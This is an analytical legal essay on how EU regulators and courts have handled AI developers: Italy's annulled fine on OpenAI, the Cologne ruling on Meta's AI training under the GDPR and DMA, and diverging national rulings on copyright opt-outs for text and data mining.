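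The Garante opened penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million that November and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach, had not identified a legal basis before using personal data to train its models, and had no system for checking users' ages. It kept jurisdiction over the infringements it considered finished before February 2024 and referred the continuing ones to the Irish authority.

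On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. She relied on the Board's 2019 opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority at any time before a final decision. The opinion deals "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the Garante took this to mean that cases about finished infringements could stay in Italy. The judge rejected this reading because "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine what kind of infringement had occurred before it knew which authority could investigate.

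Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this unpersuasive because the judgment removes Italy's jurisdiction over the finished infringements without establishing that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set up a subsidiary and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending cases could collapse.

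The judge's test lets a company choose its regulator in the middle of an investigation, and it rests on an opinion that she described as soft law. She had good reason to want a simple test that all authorities can apply in the same way, but a preliminary reference would have been a better way to settle the point. In June 2026 PPC Land reported that the Garante might still appeal to Italy's highest court. Christakis noted in March that no other European authority had taken a final decision on ChatGPT's launch (Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026)), so there is still no official answer on whether OpenAI trained those early models lawfully.

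### How often the Board has to vote

Most cross-border cases end without a vote. In 2025, authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, 572 of which led to final decisions, according to the EDPB. The Board adopted nine binding decisions under Article 65 between 2020 and 2023, but no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025.

The Board attributes these figures to authorities being better at reaching consensus. That is plausible, since its earlier decisions settled several points that used to divide them. But the figures would look the same if authorities had become reluctant to object, or if the hardest cases were taking longer. A dispute can't reach the Board until the lead authority has written a draft. In September 2026 Ireland fined Google more than €400 million over complaints that went back to 2018 (The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m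 a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026)).

The votes resumed on 28 May 2026 with a much smaller case. Belgium's authority wanted to dismiss a complaint about cookie banners on the website of the public broadcaster VRT because it said noyb had abused the right to complain. Austria's authority objected, and the Board told Belgium to examine the complaint properly (EDPB (2026)). The dispute was about whether Belgium had to deal with the complaint, so the Board has not yet addressed the cookie banners.

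The legislature has tried to speed up cross-border cases with Regulation 2025/2518, usually called the GDPR Procedural Regulation, which applies to cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*). It replaces each country's criteria for deciding whether a complaint is admissible with a common set (MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*). An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, or 12 if the case is simple, and the most complex cases can be extended by up to 12 months. Lead authorities must also send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that disagreements come up before the draft is finished.

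These deadlines address the slowest stage. If the longest one had applied to noyb's complaint about Facebook from the day it arrived, Ireland would have had to finish investigating by August 2020, more than a year before it circulated its draft. But the regulation does little about what happens after a fine, and it does not coordinate regulators' work with lawsuits that people bring directly against companies. Some critics expected the reform to backfire. PPC Land reported in April 2025, before the text was final, that the reform could create about ten types of procedure.

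### What changes with a single enforcer

The duties on general-purpose AI models avoid several of these problems. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a provider has no national lead authority, so it could not escape a pending case by opening an office in Dublin. Other regulators also cannot delay a Commission decision by objecting to it. Judging by the WhatsApp and Facebook cases, this might shorten a case by about a quarter. Most of the remaining time in those cases went to the investigation, and a short-staffed AI Office could be just as slow as the Irish authority.

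Central enforcement also removes a useful check. In all three disputes in the table, the lead authority took the more lenient view, and pressure from other authorities raised the fine more than fourfold. The AI Act has a European AI Board with a representative from each member state, but Marcelin notes that it can only advise and coordinate. It cannot overrule the Commission as the EDPB overruled Ireland, so that check would have to come from lawsuits.

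Data protection authorities, meanwhile, keep their own powers over personal data in training sets, and Meta's AI training has already divided regulators and courts.

The independence that lawsuits have under the GDPR applies only partly under the AI Act. The Hungarian ruling rests on Article 79 of the GDPR, which expressly lets people sue a company that has misused their data. The AI Act has no equivalent for Articles 53 and 55. A judge who accepts a claim on another basis, such as German unfair competition law, would be about as free as the Vienna appeal court was, unless the Commission has already decided the case or opened proceedings.

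Once the Commission has issued a decision, a judge would probably have less freedom than under the GDPR, because the *Masterfoods* rule, which gives the Commission's decision precedence over a national court's own view, very likely applies. The GDPR gives a national authority's decision no such precedence. Before the Commission decides, reconciling the two readings would require a preliminary reference, and the Düsseldorf judges who asked about Facebook's advertising waited more than two years for their answer.

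## How courts and regulators judged Meta's AI training

Data protection authorities in Ireland and Hamburg and two German courts considered Meta's plan to train AI models on Facebook and Instagram posts. The judges in Cologne had to apply the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as well as the GDPR. The Commission is the only public enforcer of the DMA, so the judges were in much the same position as a court hearing a claim under Article 53 of the AI Act. They ruled eleven days after receiving the application.

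### From the pause to the restart

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority, its lead authority under the one-stop-shop, that it wanted to train its large language model on public content from adult users in the EU. In June it announced training would start on 26 June. The privacy group noyb said it had filed complaints in 11 countries, asking the authorities there to use the urgency procedure. The Irish authority also had concerns and asked Meta to wait. Meta paused the plan without a formal order.

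In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training in general. In December the Board accepted that a developer may be able to rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require users' consent. It gave authorities criteria for judging individual cases but did not rule on Meta's plan.

Meta revised the plan and announced in April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, listed improvements that Meta had made on the regulator's recommendation, including a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and better filtering of the data. Meta also had to report by October on how well its safeguards worked.

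Many readers took this as permission, although the authority had never declared the training lawful and had promised to keep assessing compliance. Agence Europe's headline was *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025). Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, more cautiously inferred that the authority did not object. The authority had not circulated a draft decision, so the other authorities could give feedback but could not take a dispute to the Board.

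Ireland's Data Protection Commission used the same informal method when LinkedIn planned to train AI on its members' data, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). But the Commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of personal data for AI training, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### Who could sue in Cologne

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for an injunction on 12 May 2025. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and ruled for Meta the next day. The case covered only what users had published on Facebook and Instagram, not their conversations with Meta's AI.

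The court rejected Meta's arguments that the association had no right to sue over the DMA and that enforcement by the Commission took priority over private enforcement. Article 42 of the DMA expressly allows consumer groups to bring collective lawsuits over breaches by the largest platforms, and the judges saw no sign that such lawsuits are secondary to the Commission's enforcement. They left open whether individual users could rely on the provision in question.

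This helps consumer groups that want to sue under the AI Act, because Article 110 adds the Act to the same EU list of laws that can be enforced through collective lawsuits. The help is limited, since the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 42.

### Legitimate interest under the GDPR

A company that relies on legitimate interests must have a genuine and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The Cologne court applied this test only provisionally, as is usual in urgent proceedings. Meta had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

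The court accepted that Meta had an interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits. The consumer association suggested that Meta could instead use anonymised data, synthetic data, or only users' exchanges with its AI. The court found none of these alternatives reliable enough.

The court found it harder to weigh this interest against those of users. It found that users could reasonably have expected AI training only for posts published from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. For older posts, it relied on Meta's safeguards. Users had about six weeks to object and could make their posts private, and Meta would remove some identifying details before training.

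The court acknowledged that these safeguards do little for people who appear in someone else's posts, because only the account holder can object. Nobody can object for institutional accounts, such as schools'. The court still considered the likely harm small, because the posts were already public and information that appears only once tends to get lost in a huge dataset.

The court also gave Meta's interest more weight because the AI Act aims to make the EU a leader in trustworthy AI. It thus used the Act to support a permissive reading of the GDPR before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

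Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) welcomes the ruling as a balance between innovation and fundamental rights. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch, in *AI hot mess*, argues that the judges could not assess the risks properly because they never established what the model was for. Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model. A tool that only searches Facebook might never reveal personal data from its training, but people are likely to extract such data from a widely available model like Llama. The court recognised that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, but it discussed the planned assistant much more than Llama's other uses.

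### Sensitive data about other people

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies. In its 2023 ruling on Facebook, the Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole dataset if a company collects it in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest, and no exception applies to the sensitive data.

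The Cologne court accepted that Meta's dataset would contain sensitive data. Meta could rely on the exception for data that people have clearly made public when users had published such information about themselves. The exception did not cover posts about someone else, such as a comment on a friend's illness.

The judges nevertheless allowed Meta to use those posts. They held that when a developer does not deliberately target sensitive data, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed, an idea they borrowed from a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. They reasoned that nobody could otherwise train generative AI on large datasets under the GDPR, even though the legislature had acknowledged in the AI Act that such models need vast amounts of data.

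The judgment is weakest on how people can get their data removed. A search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but a developer cannot reliably remove a post's influence from a finished model. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that later objections affect only future training. Meta promised the court that it would not use deleted data again, and the judges thought this would let the information fade from later models, but it leaves the current model unchanged.

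Freshfields finds the search engine comparison compelling and considers a ban disproportionate. Pesch replies that the GDPR never allows companies to process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interests. The court was also unsure of its own theory and wrote that judges would have to consider a preliminary reference in full proceedings.

### Combining data under the DMA

Article 5(2)(b) of the DMA applies to "gatekeepers", the large platform companies the Commission has designated. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its core platform services with personal data from another service unless it has given the user a specific choice and the user has consented. Facebook and Instagram are separate core services, and Meta planned to put posts from both into one training dataset.

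The Cologne court held that Meta would not be "combining" data by putting partly de-identified fragments from millions of accounts into an unstructured dataset. In the court's view, a gatekeeper combines data only if it deliberately links information about the same person. Meta would need a user's consent, for example, to match her Facebook comments with her Instagram photos to build a profile of her.

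The judges based this partly on the history of the rule, which grew out of the German competition authority's case against Facebook over user profiles. They also found it hard to see how one user could consent to combining everyone's data. And they did not think the legislature had considered AI training when it wrote the rule.

They acknowledged arguments on the other side. The English word "combining" can cover both meanings, and some German legal scholars think pooling data from several platforms to train AI breaches the rule. The DMA is also meant to stop gatekeepers from exploiting the advantages of collecting data across their services, and a larger dataset could give Meta such an advantage whether or not it knows which posts belong to the same person.

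Pesch makes this argument too, and adds that a rule against accumulating data should apply whether or not the legislature foresaw a particular technology. She concedes that probably nobody, including Meta, knows how much the posts will improve its models. The court's reading fits the rule's history better, while hers fits its purpose better. A preliminary reference would have been justified.

The consumer association did not rely on Article 5(2)(c), which restricts a gatekeeper's use of personal data from a core platform service in other services provided separately. That provision does not seem to require a link between two records about the same person. A claimant could argue that Meta was using Facebook posts to develop a separate AI service, so the ruling does not settle whether the DMA permits the training.

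### A decision that the court could not read in full

Meta also relied on a Commission decision of 23 April 2025. The decision mattered because the DMA forbids national courts from contradicting Commission decisions. The Commission had not yet published this one, and Meta gave the court only an excerpt, citing confidentiality.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne quoted a passage from the decision that described combining as involving data about the same person, and found that this agreed with its own reading. But it noted that the excerpt did not show whether the description was meant to be exhaustive. The court therefore used the decision only as additional support.

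Freshfields claims that the decision goes much further, and that the Commission itself distinguished between combining individual users' data and using aggregated or de-identified data for purposes such as AI training. The court did not find this distinction in the excerpt. Pesch writes that the published decision does not elaborate on the scope of the rule, and that the court took one paragraph out of context.

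Her timeline mistakenly gives the published decision the document number of the European Commission's *Commission decision opening proceedings pursuant to Article 20(1) of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2024), which began the investigation a year earlier. However, the Commission also told other regulators that the 2025 decision was about personal data for targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It had found that Meta broke the law by making users choose between paying and accepting personalised ads, and it fined the company €200 million (see MLex's *EU publishes Meta's non-compliance decision over DMA* (2025)). Pesch's description is therefore more convincing than Freshfields'. The Commission had probably not taken a position on AI training, so the ruling neither followed nor contradicted it on that point.

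Another criticism is that the ruling conflicts with the view of the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. PPC Land's *AI training exemption saves Meta from DMA data combination penalties* argues that the authority's 2019 Facebook decision prohibited combining data across services without voluntary consent, whatever the purpose. The ruling and the 2019 decision are in some tension, since both concern the market power a company gains by accumulating data. But the 2019 decision applied competition law to user profiles, years before the DMA existed. Even if the purpose makes no difference, a court still has to decide whether the company is combining data at all.

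Much of what is known about the hearing comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Pesch. One was involved on the consumer association's side and the other was an independent observer. According to them:

- the hearing lasted six hours, three of which went on the DMA;
- Meta at first refused to provide the decision, then emailed an excerpt of less than two pages;
- the judges suggested postponing the training by two or three months, or starting with data from one platform, but Meta refused;
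- after reading the excerpt, the judges said that the plan would clearly breach the DMA.

The next day they ruled the opposite way. The three-page official minutes do not record the discussion, so they neither confirm nor refute this account. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, and Pesch acknowledges that this is not suspicious in itself. She also speculates about political pressure, but her sources' account does not establish that there was any.

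The Commission published its decision less than four weeks after the ruling, so the judges could have read it in full after a two-month postponement. They wrote that they had no opportunity in the urgent proceedings to seek the Commission's opinion or refer a question to the Court of Justice. EU law does not prohibit courts from referring questions in urgent proceedings, but neither the Court's answer nor the Commission's opinion was likely to arrive before 27 May.

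This problem could be worse for a court hearing an urgent claim under Article 55 of the AI Act, because a Commission decision about a model's dangers may contain information that the Commission cannot publish at all. A judge who sees only the passages the provider has selected cannot tell whether a ruling would contradict the rest of the decision. The Commission could send the court a confidential version directly, but would have to do so within days.

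### How the regulators and the court influenced each other

Hamburg's authority, which supervises Meta's German office, had been planning to prohibit training on data from people in Germany for at least three months and had given Meta until 26 May to respond, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). The authority's commissioner also spoke at the Cologne hearing.

Pesch's sources recall him expressing serious concerns there and abandoning his authority's 2024 position that language models do not contain personal data. The judges described a narrower disagreement, in which he accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that the training was necessary in principle, but had doubts about particularly intrusive data, such as credit card numbers and vehicle number plates.

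He also thought that users could expect the training only from about 27 May 2025, eleven months later than the court's date. The difference matters because almost everything in the initial dataset would then date from before users could reasonably expect the training. But he and the court disagreed about how to apply the law to the facts, not about what "legitimate interest" means.

The court gave weight to the Irish authority's position. The judges wrote that their assessment agreed with Ireland's, as the Hamburg commissioner had described it to them, and they saw no reason to reject safeguards that regulators had spent months developing. According to Pesch's sources, the court said at the hearing that it would probably have to follow the Irish assessment. She objects that the Irish statement of 21 May was one page long, contained no legal reasoning and was published the night before the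 hearing. The court also gave its own reasons, so it is impossible to know whether it would have ruled differently without the statement.

On 27 May, Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped his urgency procedure against Meta in light of the court's ruling and in agreement with the other German authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order against initiating*. The interim ruling, in a case between a consumer association and Meta, did not legally oblige him to stop, but he wanted a consistent European position. Meta began training the same day.

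Within a week, the authorities and the court had all let the training go ahead, on the basis of very little settled law. The Irish authority had reserved judgment, the court had cited the Irish position in a provisional review, and Hamburg then deferred to the court. If the AI Office informally told a provider that its safeguards looked adequate, a national court and other authorities could come to rely on that view in the same way, even though none of them would have to.

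### After the training began

The Dutch foundation SOMI tried again on 27 June, before the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein. The court dismissed the application on 12 August without deciding whether the training was lawful. It held that the case was not urgent because SOMI had known about the plan since Meta's announcement in April but had waited more than two months to apply.

Pesch criticises this because SOMI was challenging training that was already under way, whereas the Cologne case concerned a future plan. She adds that important details, including that Meta was training Llama, became clear only at the Cologne hearing. Under the court's approach, claimants who sue early must ask a judge to assess a plan that the company has not fully explained, but those who wait for the details may lose the right to an urgent order. By then some effects are permanent, because the data are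 already in the model.

The Cologne ruling could not be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, as PwC Deutschland explains in *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025). Full proceedings remained possible, according to Heise's *Urgent decision*, and would have allowed the judges to hear more evidence and refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. No judgment in full proceedings appears to have followed, so the provisional ruling is still the main German authority on Meta's AI training.

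The Commission may soon clarify its view of the DMA. In October 2025 it published a draft of its joint *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* with the European Data Protection Board. In the draft's examples of combining data, a gatekeeper uses a user's interests or behaviour on different services to personalise content. These examples fit the Cologne court's reading, but the passage does not limit combining to user profiles or address AI training. Taylor Wessing's *DMA and GDPR alignment* concludes that a gatekeeper would need consent if AI training required it to combine the same user's data from different services.

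The Commission expected to publish the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). If the guidelines define combining more broadly, Meta could need consent for future training that the Cologne court would have allowed without it.

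## Different readings of the duty to respect copyright opt-outs

National courts influence one of the duties on general-purpose AI models even if nobody can sue over the AI Act itself. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy for finding and respecting opt-outs, but relies on Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive for what an opt-out is. National courts interpret that provision in ordinary copyright cases, so a Danish judge's ruling on what counts as a valid opt-out also bears on what the AI Office should expect from OpenAI or Mistral.

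### A copyright term in the AI Act

Article 4 of the directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. The exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. A provider then needs the rightholder's permission to mine the work.

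An opt-out written as code for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, is plainly machine-readable. It is less clear whether a sentence on a website's terms page qualifies, because a crawler can download it without understanding it. Under a recital of the directive, opt-outs should be machine-readable, but the recital lists a website's terms and conditions as one example. The German Copyright Act requires opt-outs for works online to be machine-readable, while Article 4(3) of the directive mentions machine-readable means only as an example.

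The European Commission accepts in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) that the Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 4(3) means. But the AI Office needs a working interpretation now.

Because Article 53 concerns the provider's policy as a whole, a provider that accidentally misses one notice may infringe copyright without breaching the AI Act. But if plain-language notices are valid opt-outs, a policy of ignoring all of them is very unlikely to be adequate.

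### Four rulings on what counts as an opt-out

The Danish Maritime and Commercial Court adopted the easiest test for rightholders to meet. In October 2025 it held that a ban on scraping or data mining could be an "appropriate" reservation even if it appeared only in a privacy or data policy on an ordinary web page. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* points out that this effectively treats anything the public can read online as machine-readable.

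A year earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had been stricter in a case between the publisher DPG Media and the media-monitoring company HowardsHome. It required a reservation of rights that automated systems can detect and process in practice, though it did not prescribe a technical standard.

Two courts in Hamburg disagreed about the same reservation of rights, which appeared in the terms and conditions of a platform where the stock photographer Robert Kneschke had published his work. Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, because the free dataset it built covered that work. The dataset has 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, and developers use it to train AI models.

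In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research, which rightholders cannot opt out of. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the platform's terms were a valid opt-out, but it suggested that they were, because large language models can process ordinary text. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the prevailing view was that such terms can't be a valid opt-out.

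The regional court also relied on Article 53 of the AI Act, reasoning that the "state-of-the-art technologies" it mentions include AI applications that can understand natural language. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the court used Article 53 to interpret copyright law, and Article 53 takes its definition of an opt-out from copyright law.

In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, but it found the opt-out in the platform's terms ineffective. It had to decide this point because it applied the general exception in Article 4 as well as the research exception. In its view, a machine must be able to interpret a reservation well enough for an automated process to exclude the content. The platform's terms did not mention text and data mining by name, so a machine would have had to infer whether they covered it.

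The court judged this by the technology of the second half of 2021, around the time of LAION's copying. Language models with this ability were not yet widely available then. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion on identical facts from 2025. The two Hamburg courts may therefore disagree less about the law than about what machines could do in 2021. The Danish ruling diverges more clearly, since a notice can apparently pass that court's test without any machine understanding it.

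None of the four rulings was about training a model. The Dutch and Danish cases did not involve AI training, and LAION copied the photographs so that an existing model could check whether they matched their descriptions. A company that trains its own model on the dataset makes new copies later, so a notice that did not bind LAION in 2021 might bind that company in 2026. The AI Act's penalties also apply to the company if it is a provider, but not to LAION for its dataset.

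### The Code of Practice and the missing list

Providers that sign the Code of Practice commit to use crawlers that respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which pages crawlers may visit. They also commit to respect later versions from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an international standards body, if these are workable for both sides. The commitment also covers other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies adopt or that stakeholders agree on in a process run by the Commission.

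The Commission wants that process to produce a list of machine-readable opt-out protocols. It closed a consultation on 23 January 2026, after extending the deadline by two weeks (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*). The Commission will expect signatories and other providers to respect the listed protocols, and it plans to review the list at least every two years (CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*).

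CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a picture industry summary of the consultation, reports strong disagreement among stakeholders and an evaluation of seven protocols. *Copyright & AI* (2026), on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, reports that the first workshop, in June 2026, produced no more agreement and that the Commission delayed the second. CCIA complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. The list had apparently still not appeared by 19 October, when Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) described the situation as "No agreed standard".

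One candidate is TDMRep, a protocol from French publishers that lets a website attach an opt-out and licensing terms to its content. The Disruptive Competition Project blog argues that TDMRep's opt-out adds nothing to robots.txt and could contradict it. For example, a website might reserve its content through TDMRep but allow OpenAI's crawler in robots.txt. Another candidate, CAWG, attaches the opt-out to the file itself, such as a photograph. The blog objects that anyone can alter this metadata and that platforms routinely strip it when they compress files.

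The law firm Garrigues worries about creators who don't have their own website. Robots.txt is useless for a photograph that circulates by email or messaging app, so a test based only on websites would mainly protect large rightholders. Both criticisms are sound, because a mark inside a file can disappear and a photographer such as Kneschke cannot edit the robots.txt file of a platform that sells his pictures. The Commission has been studying a register that could help such creators by recognising works from their digital fingerprints, wherever copies appear.

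Even good protocols need a shared vocabulary for telling crawlers whether a publisher objects to AI training, search or both. An IETF working group has been trying to write one. In December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, and neither was close to consensus, according to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, whose author co-edits the draft. The internet company Cloudflare and a group of publishers had meanwhile launched their own vocabularies.

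Providers could learn from a published list what the AI Office expects, but the list could not change copyright law. A provider that respected every listed protocol could satisfy the AI Office and still lose a copyright case in Denmark over an opt-out notice written in plain language.

### One notice under every test

Suppose a local newspaper puts one sentence on its terms page: "We prohibit automated copying and data mining of our articles." It adds no robots.txt rule or other technical signal. In 2026 a provider copies the articles to train a general-purpose model.

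| Test | Was AI training at issue? | Technical date | Does the notice count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | No | None known | Yes |
| Amsterdam District Court | No | None known | Only if automated systems can detect and process it in practice |
| Hamburg Regional Court | No, but the dataset served AI training | None known, but the court relied on the abilities of language models | Probably |
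| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | No, but the dataset served AI training | Second half of 2021 | Probably not in 2021; uncertain in 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Yes | Current robots.txt and agreed protocols | The specific commitments do not cover it |
| Commission's planned list | Yes | Review at least every two years | Unlikely, since the Commission is looking for technical protocols |

Under the Higher Regional Court's test, the answer for 2026 depends on evidence about technology. The newspaper's notice expressly mentions data mining, unlike the one in Kneschke's case, and the provider could hardly argue that language models cannot understand it. The provider would probably argue, as LAION did on appeal, that software must be able to find, understand and classify restrictions without mistakes. That is much harder across millions of websites, in many languages and with widely varying wording.

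The newspaper probably has the better argument in 2026, at least against a large provider. A crawler could check a website's terms once instead of for every article, and this would cost little compared with training. But a judge could reasonably want proof that this works reliably. The newspaper could avoid most of the uncertainty by also adding a rule to robots.txt.

If the provider copied the articles in the United States, the newspaper might have no copyright claim in Europe. But since recital 106 extends the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs to training abroad, the AI Office would still have to decide whether the newspaper's notice counts as an opt-out. It would have four national rulings to consider and no binding answer from the Court of Justice.

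### Whether a trained model contains copies

A rightholder who never opted out may still have a claim if the finished model contains a copy of the work. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics on this basis. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the mining exception generally covers AI training but not memorisation, where a model reproduces complete training data. The court found that OpenAI's models had done this, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*.

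A user may be able to retrieve a text's exact words from a model with a prompt, even though the model does not store the text as a hard drive does (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the concept of reproduction too far and undermined the mining exception. His objection has some force, because a developer cannot know in advance everything a model will memorise. But if a simple prompt produces a complete song lyric, a songwriter has good reason to say that the provider is distributing a copy.

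A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The picture agency Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an illegal copy that the company was bringing into the country. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

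The two courts did not necessarily interpret the same duty differently. The London judge applied a British rule on importing and dealing in illegal copies, the models were different, and the Munich court had evidence of memorised lyrics. The Court of Justice cannot resolve any disagreement between the two courts about what a copy is. British courts have been unable to send it copyright questions since the Brexit transition period ended in December 2020, and its new rulings do not bind them.

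Under the Munich approach, a provider's copyright policy under Article 53 would have to prevent memorisation as well as respect opt-outs. The provider might also need a licence to offer the model in Germany, even if it trained the model elsewhere. The Code's copyright chapter aims to reduce the risk that products built on a model generate infringing material. That would help keep lyrics out of a chatbot's answers, but it would not remove a copy of them from the model.

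### Which courts must ask the Court of Justice

Courts of last instance must refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Under the *CILFIT* judgment of 1982, they need not do so if the answer cannot affect the outcome or is obvious. To rely on the second exception, the judges must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to courts in other member states and to the Court of Justice. That would be hard to claim about opt-outs after the Dutch, Danish and German rulings.

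Germany's Federal Court of Justice now faces this choice. It heard Kneschke's case on 3 September 2026 (dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026)) and plans to announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If the result depends on whether the platform's terms were machine-readable, the court should refer the question. But the Higher Regional Court also accepted the research exception. If the Federal Court of Justice agrees, the opt-out does not affect the outcome, and the court can dismiss Kneschke's claim without defining "machine-readable".

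Even a court of last instance usually has no duty to refer a question to the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Centrafarm* (1977), the Court of Justice made this exception conditional on each party being able to start full proceedings, or insist on them, and on the court in those proceedings being able to refer the question. The exception makes sense because an interim order is provisional and a claimant may need protection within days.

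The weakness of a provisional ruling is that the parties may never go on to a full trial, as apparently happened after the Cologne ruling on Meta's AI training. A provider that loses an urgent case over an opt-out might change its crawler instead, and a publisher that loses might not want to pay for another lawsuit. The provisional reading can then influence other courts for years.

It is hard to force a court to refer a question to the Court of Justice. Since the *Köbler* judgment of 2003, a person can claim damages from a member state if its highest court has clearly broken EU law. The Commission can also take the member state to the Court of Justice, and in 2018 it won such a case against France because the country's highest administrative court had failed to refer a tax question. Neither remedy is quick, and neither helps when a lower court chooses not to refer. All four courts that considered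 opt-outs decided their cases without referring a question.

### The wait in *Like Company v Google*

*Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. The claimant runs Hungarian websites, one of which reported in 2023 that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that when a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, it added details of a pool that the article had not mentioned. Like Company claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini's models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. It relies on a special right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles.

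Most of the dates come from the Digital Policy Alert tracker. The original date for the opinion comes from Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*.

| Step | Date | Time since the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A Budapest court refers four questions | 3 April 2025 | |
| Hearing | 10 March 2026 | 11 months |
| Original date for the Advocate General's opinion | 3 September 2026 | 17 months |
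| Advocate General's opinion | 3 November 2026 | 19 months |
| Judgment | Still pending in early December 2026 | More than 20 months |

An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution that the Court's judges often follow but don't have to. In this case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised them not to answer the two questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he considered that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publishers' right covers (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)).

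In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar discussed AI training for completeness and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally allows it. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers would still need lawful access to the works, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as piracy sites. Rijo adds that publishers could still opt out. Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

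Many people had expected more from the case. In its July 2026 reply to Parliament, the Commission said the Court would use the case to rule on the mining exception. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* was more cautious and called the reference "factually murky". Szpunar's advice largely confirms that warning. Even if the judges answer all four questions, they may not resolve the dispute over opt-outs, because none of the questions is about what form an opt-out must take.

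The AI Act could help future claimants bring clearer cases. In its template for training summaries, the Commission asks providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A publisher that finds its website on the list has some evidence that the provider used its content. But a small website may not be on the list, and the Commission does not ask providers to list individual articles. It recommends that providers answer rightholders' questions about particular domains, but this is voluntary.

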